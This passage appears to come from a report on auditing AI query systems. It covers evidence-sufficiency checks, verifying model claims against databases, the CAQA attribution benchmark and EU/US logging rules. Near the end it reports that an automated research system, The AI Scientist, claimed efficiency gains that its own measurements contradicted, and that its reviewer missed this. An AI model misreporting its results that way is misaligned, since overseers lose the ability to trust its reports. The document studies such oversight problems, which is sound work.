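Nasir and colleagues built an audit that checks whether an explanation contains enough evidence for its conclusion. Their software tests the same condition on three sets of data: everything in the graph, the observations recorded as support for the finding, and the observations the reader actually receives. Keeping the tests separate prevents the software from filling a gap in the explanation with a fact the reader can't see. These tests caught the two share-price findings that lacked their trading volumes. After repairs, all 21 findings passed.

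A recalculation of the waiting-time figures from the source data matched the publisher's workbook for all 532 providers that had figures. A second program, built with standard validation tools, gave the same results for every provider. This is good evidence that the arithmetic is right, and it means an organisation could run this kind of audit with existing tools. Checks of the financial sources found scaling errors. Nobody has tested whether the audit helps human auditors. Participants in an earlier study only rated which explanations they preferred.

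Ozturk and Aydiner work for the organisation that develops the software they evaluated, and they report several failures. In one experiment, they tried to make a model's weights more traceable. The system was supposed to select a single unit of knowledge for each question and apply only that unit's change to the weights, so that an auditor would know which unit had produced the answer. It failed in all 15 cases.

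Other results were positive but narrow. When the researchers changed a value in a source, the model's answer changed with it in all five cases, but they didn't complete the rest of the planned test. Two programs for verifying audit records agreed on all six checks for each of two artificial records, but a separate disclosure from the live system was not accepted. The researchers haven't yet tested whether an auditor can recover the exact sources behind an answer after a system update, which is what an overseer would need most.

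### Checking a model's claims against a database

An overseer can also use structured data in the opposite direction, to check prose that a model wrote without it. Suppose a model writes that about four in five English health-care providers missed the 92% waiting-time threshold in August 2026. The check has four steps:

1. **Extract the claim.** The software identifies the measure, place, date and proportion.
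2. **Match the entities.** It links "English health-care providers" to the official list and "waiting-time threshold" to the right column.
3. **Query.** The database returns 441 providers below the threshold out of 532 with figures, or 82.9%.
4. **Compare.** The software decides whether 82.9% is close enough to "about four in five".

Each step can go wrong. A provider at exactly 92% meets the threshold, so a query that counted it as a miss could give a different total. Matching people is especially risky, as in the earlier mix-up over the surname Lozano.

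The comparison needs at least three possible verdicts:

| Claim | What the store contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Acme is based in Norway. | s2, which matches | Supported |
| Acme is based in Sweden. | s2, and a rule that a company has one head office | Contradicted |
| Acme operates Lakeside Plant. | Nothing about Lakeside Plant | Not found |

The last claim may well be true, because a company can operate several plants and the store may not list them all. Without the rule about head offices, the second claim would also be marked "not found". A missing statement is evidence against a claim only if the store is complete for that subject.

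Treating "not found" as "false" can lead software to reject many true claims. Suppose a model makes 100 claims, of which 90 are true, and an error-free store covers 40% of both the true and the false ones. The check confirms 36 true claims, contradicts 4 false ones and leaves 60 unresolved. If the software rejected the unresolved claims as well as the contradicted ones, it would reject 64 claims, 54 of which are true. Reports on such systems therefore need to give coverage as well as accuracy, because a checker that was right about all 40 claims it could resolve would have 100% accuracy but only 40% coverage.

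When the source is text, it is also hard to tell whether it contradicts a claim or just doesn't address it. Ozturk and Aydiner tested two simple scoring methods on pairs of examples, one with a source that contradicted the claim and one with a source that didn't address it. Guessing would have scored 0.5, and they had set a minimum of 0.65. Both methods scored 0.008, so they put nearly every pair in the wrong order. This is probably because a contradicting passage, such as "Acme is based in Sweden", shares most of its words with the claim, so it resembles support more than an unrelated passage does.

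### How well can models judge support?

A language model can make subtler comparisons than word matching. To test this, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, used knowledge graphs to generate a benchmark called CAQA, with 161,100 examples. They ran a query whose answer they knew and collected the statements behind it. Those statements fully support the answer. They then made three kinds of faulty evidence:

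- For partial support, they deleted some of the statements.
- For a contradiction, they replaced the answer with something else of the same type.
- For irrelevant evidence, they took unrelated statements from elsewhere in the graph.

A model rewrote each set of statements as ordinary text, and the systems under test had to classify the text. The researchers knew what they had changed, so they didn't need people to label the examples.

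None of the 25 systems handled the three faulty categories well without special training, and partial support was the hardest. In one example, the answer is that Heath Ledger plays Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*, but the cited text says only that he stars in the film. A hurried reader could easily miss the gap too. The GPT models had more trouble when the evidence formed a chain or when several facts had to apply to the same thing, and most answer paths have one of these structures.

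After training on CAQA, most of the language models scored above 0.90 (F1) in every category. The training examples were made by the same procedure as the test, which probably helped. The trained models also beat earlier specialised checkers on a different dataset, so they had learned something that applied beyond CAQA. These models are now old, and their scores before training are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

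Later evidence doesn't suggest the problem has gone away. GPT-5.6 Sol missed most of the faulty queries in the SQL experiments described earlier. Ozturk and Aydiner cite a 2026 study of research agents, which search and write reports by themselves. The agents' links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but their claims matched those pages much less often, and accuracy fell further as the agents made more searches. A model that checks citations can help an overseer decide which to read first, but a citation passing that check is weak evidence that the source fully supports the claim.

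### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends on what people use it for. A query assistant could qualify if it ranks job applicants but would not if it answers questions about museum opening hours. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate.

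These duties don't apply yet. A July 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, sets their start date at 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. Systems on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For systems it supervises directly, the EU's AI Office can also order a company to keep any data the office needs to assess compliance.

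Article 12 gives a detailed list of fields only for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Those logs must include the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. According to aai-institute's *Record-keeping*, developers of other systems must decide what to record based on the system's purpose and risks. Recording the nine fields above would go well beyond the wording of the law.

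According to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, companies that provide high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* describes the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Six months may be too short for an overseer, since a wrong fact can go unnoticed for longer.

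The GDPR rights behind noyb's complaints against OpenAI already apply, whether or not a system is high-risk. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 15* summarises the right of access, which covers where the data came from, who receives it and how long an organisation stores it. The article quoted in Agencia Tributaria's *Right to rectification* requires organisations to correct inaccurate data without undue delay and lets people have incomplete data completed. An audit log that names people is itself personal data, so they can ask to see it too.

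US banks have less guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced guidance from 2011. It recommends testing models before use, monitoring them and having independent experts challenge them, but it isn't enforceable and excludes generative AI. It also excludes software that follows fixed rules without any statistical, economic or financial theory. If a language model writes a query and an engine runs it, the guidance may cover neither part, although it would cover a credit-risk model that used the result. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that regulators planned to ask for comments on banks' use of generative AI.

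A query log helps with some of these requirements more than others:

| Requirement | What a query log contributes | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: record events | The time, query, data and result for each answer | Events outside the query, such as a user ignoring the answer |
| AI Act: human oversight | Evidence for a reviewer to examine | Finding someone competent who has time to examine it |
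| GDPR: access to personal data | Which stored facts about a person the system used, and their sources | What the model's weights encode about the person |
| GDPR: correction | Which past answers used the wrong fact | Correcting the fact and any text already sent |
| US bank guidance: monitoring | Past results to compare with what happened later | Judging whether the model's assumptions are sound |

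Some duties don't involve queries. The European Commission's *Article 26*, for example, requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system at work.

### Can a complete log be too reassuring?

An organisation can keep a perfect log that nobody reads and treat its existence as proof of oversight. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* makes the related argument that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for high-risk work. Many serious failures happen because people are unclear about who is responsible, delegate too much, or oversee poorly. The paper proposes logging more of how people and the system interact, but a record that a manager clicked "approve" doesn't show that the manager read anything.

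Having evidence on record doesn't ensure that anyone will catch an error. Rasheed and colleagues describe an automated research system, The AI Scientist, that reported that its new method made training more efficient, although its own measurements showed 23% more computation and 18% more time. The system's automatic reviewer missed the contradiction, and outside evaluators found it after hours of reading code and logs. Rasheed and colleagues conclude that systems should record links between claims and evidence, not just actions. Such links would have shortened the search, but someone would still have had to check the claim against the measurements.

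Even regular reading catches fewer errors than people might expect. If 1% of answers are wrong and a reviewer reads 100 at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If the reviewer notices only half of the errors, which is optimistic for some of the displays that have been tested with people, the chance of finding at least one falls to 39%.

Software can improve those odds by selecting which records the overseer reads. Because the log is a database, an overseer can query it for empty results, for answers containing a number that isn't in the query's result, or for cases where the system fell back on the model's own knowledge. The overseer still needs some random checks, because these filters find only the kinds of error somebody thought to look for. For example, all three would miss the error in the query that confused the owner of Riverside Plant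 with its operator.
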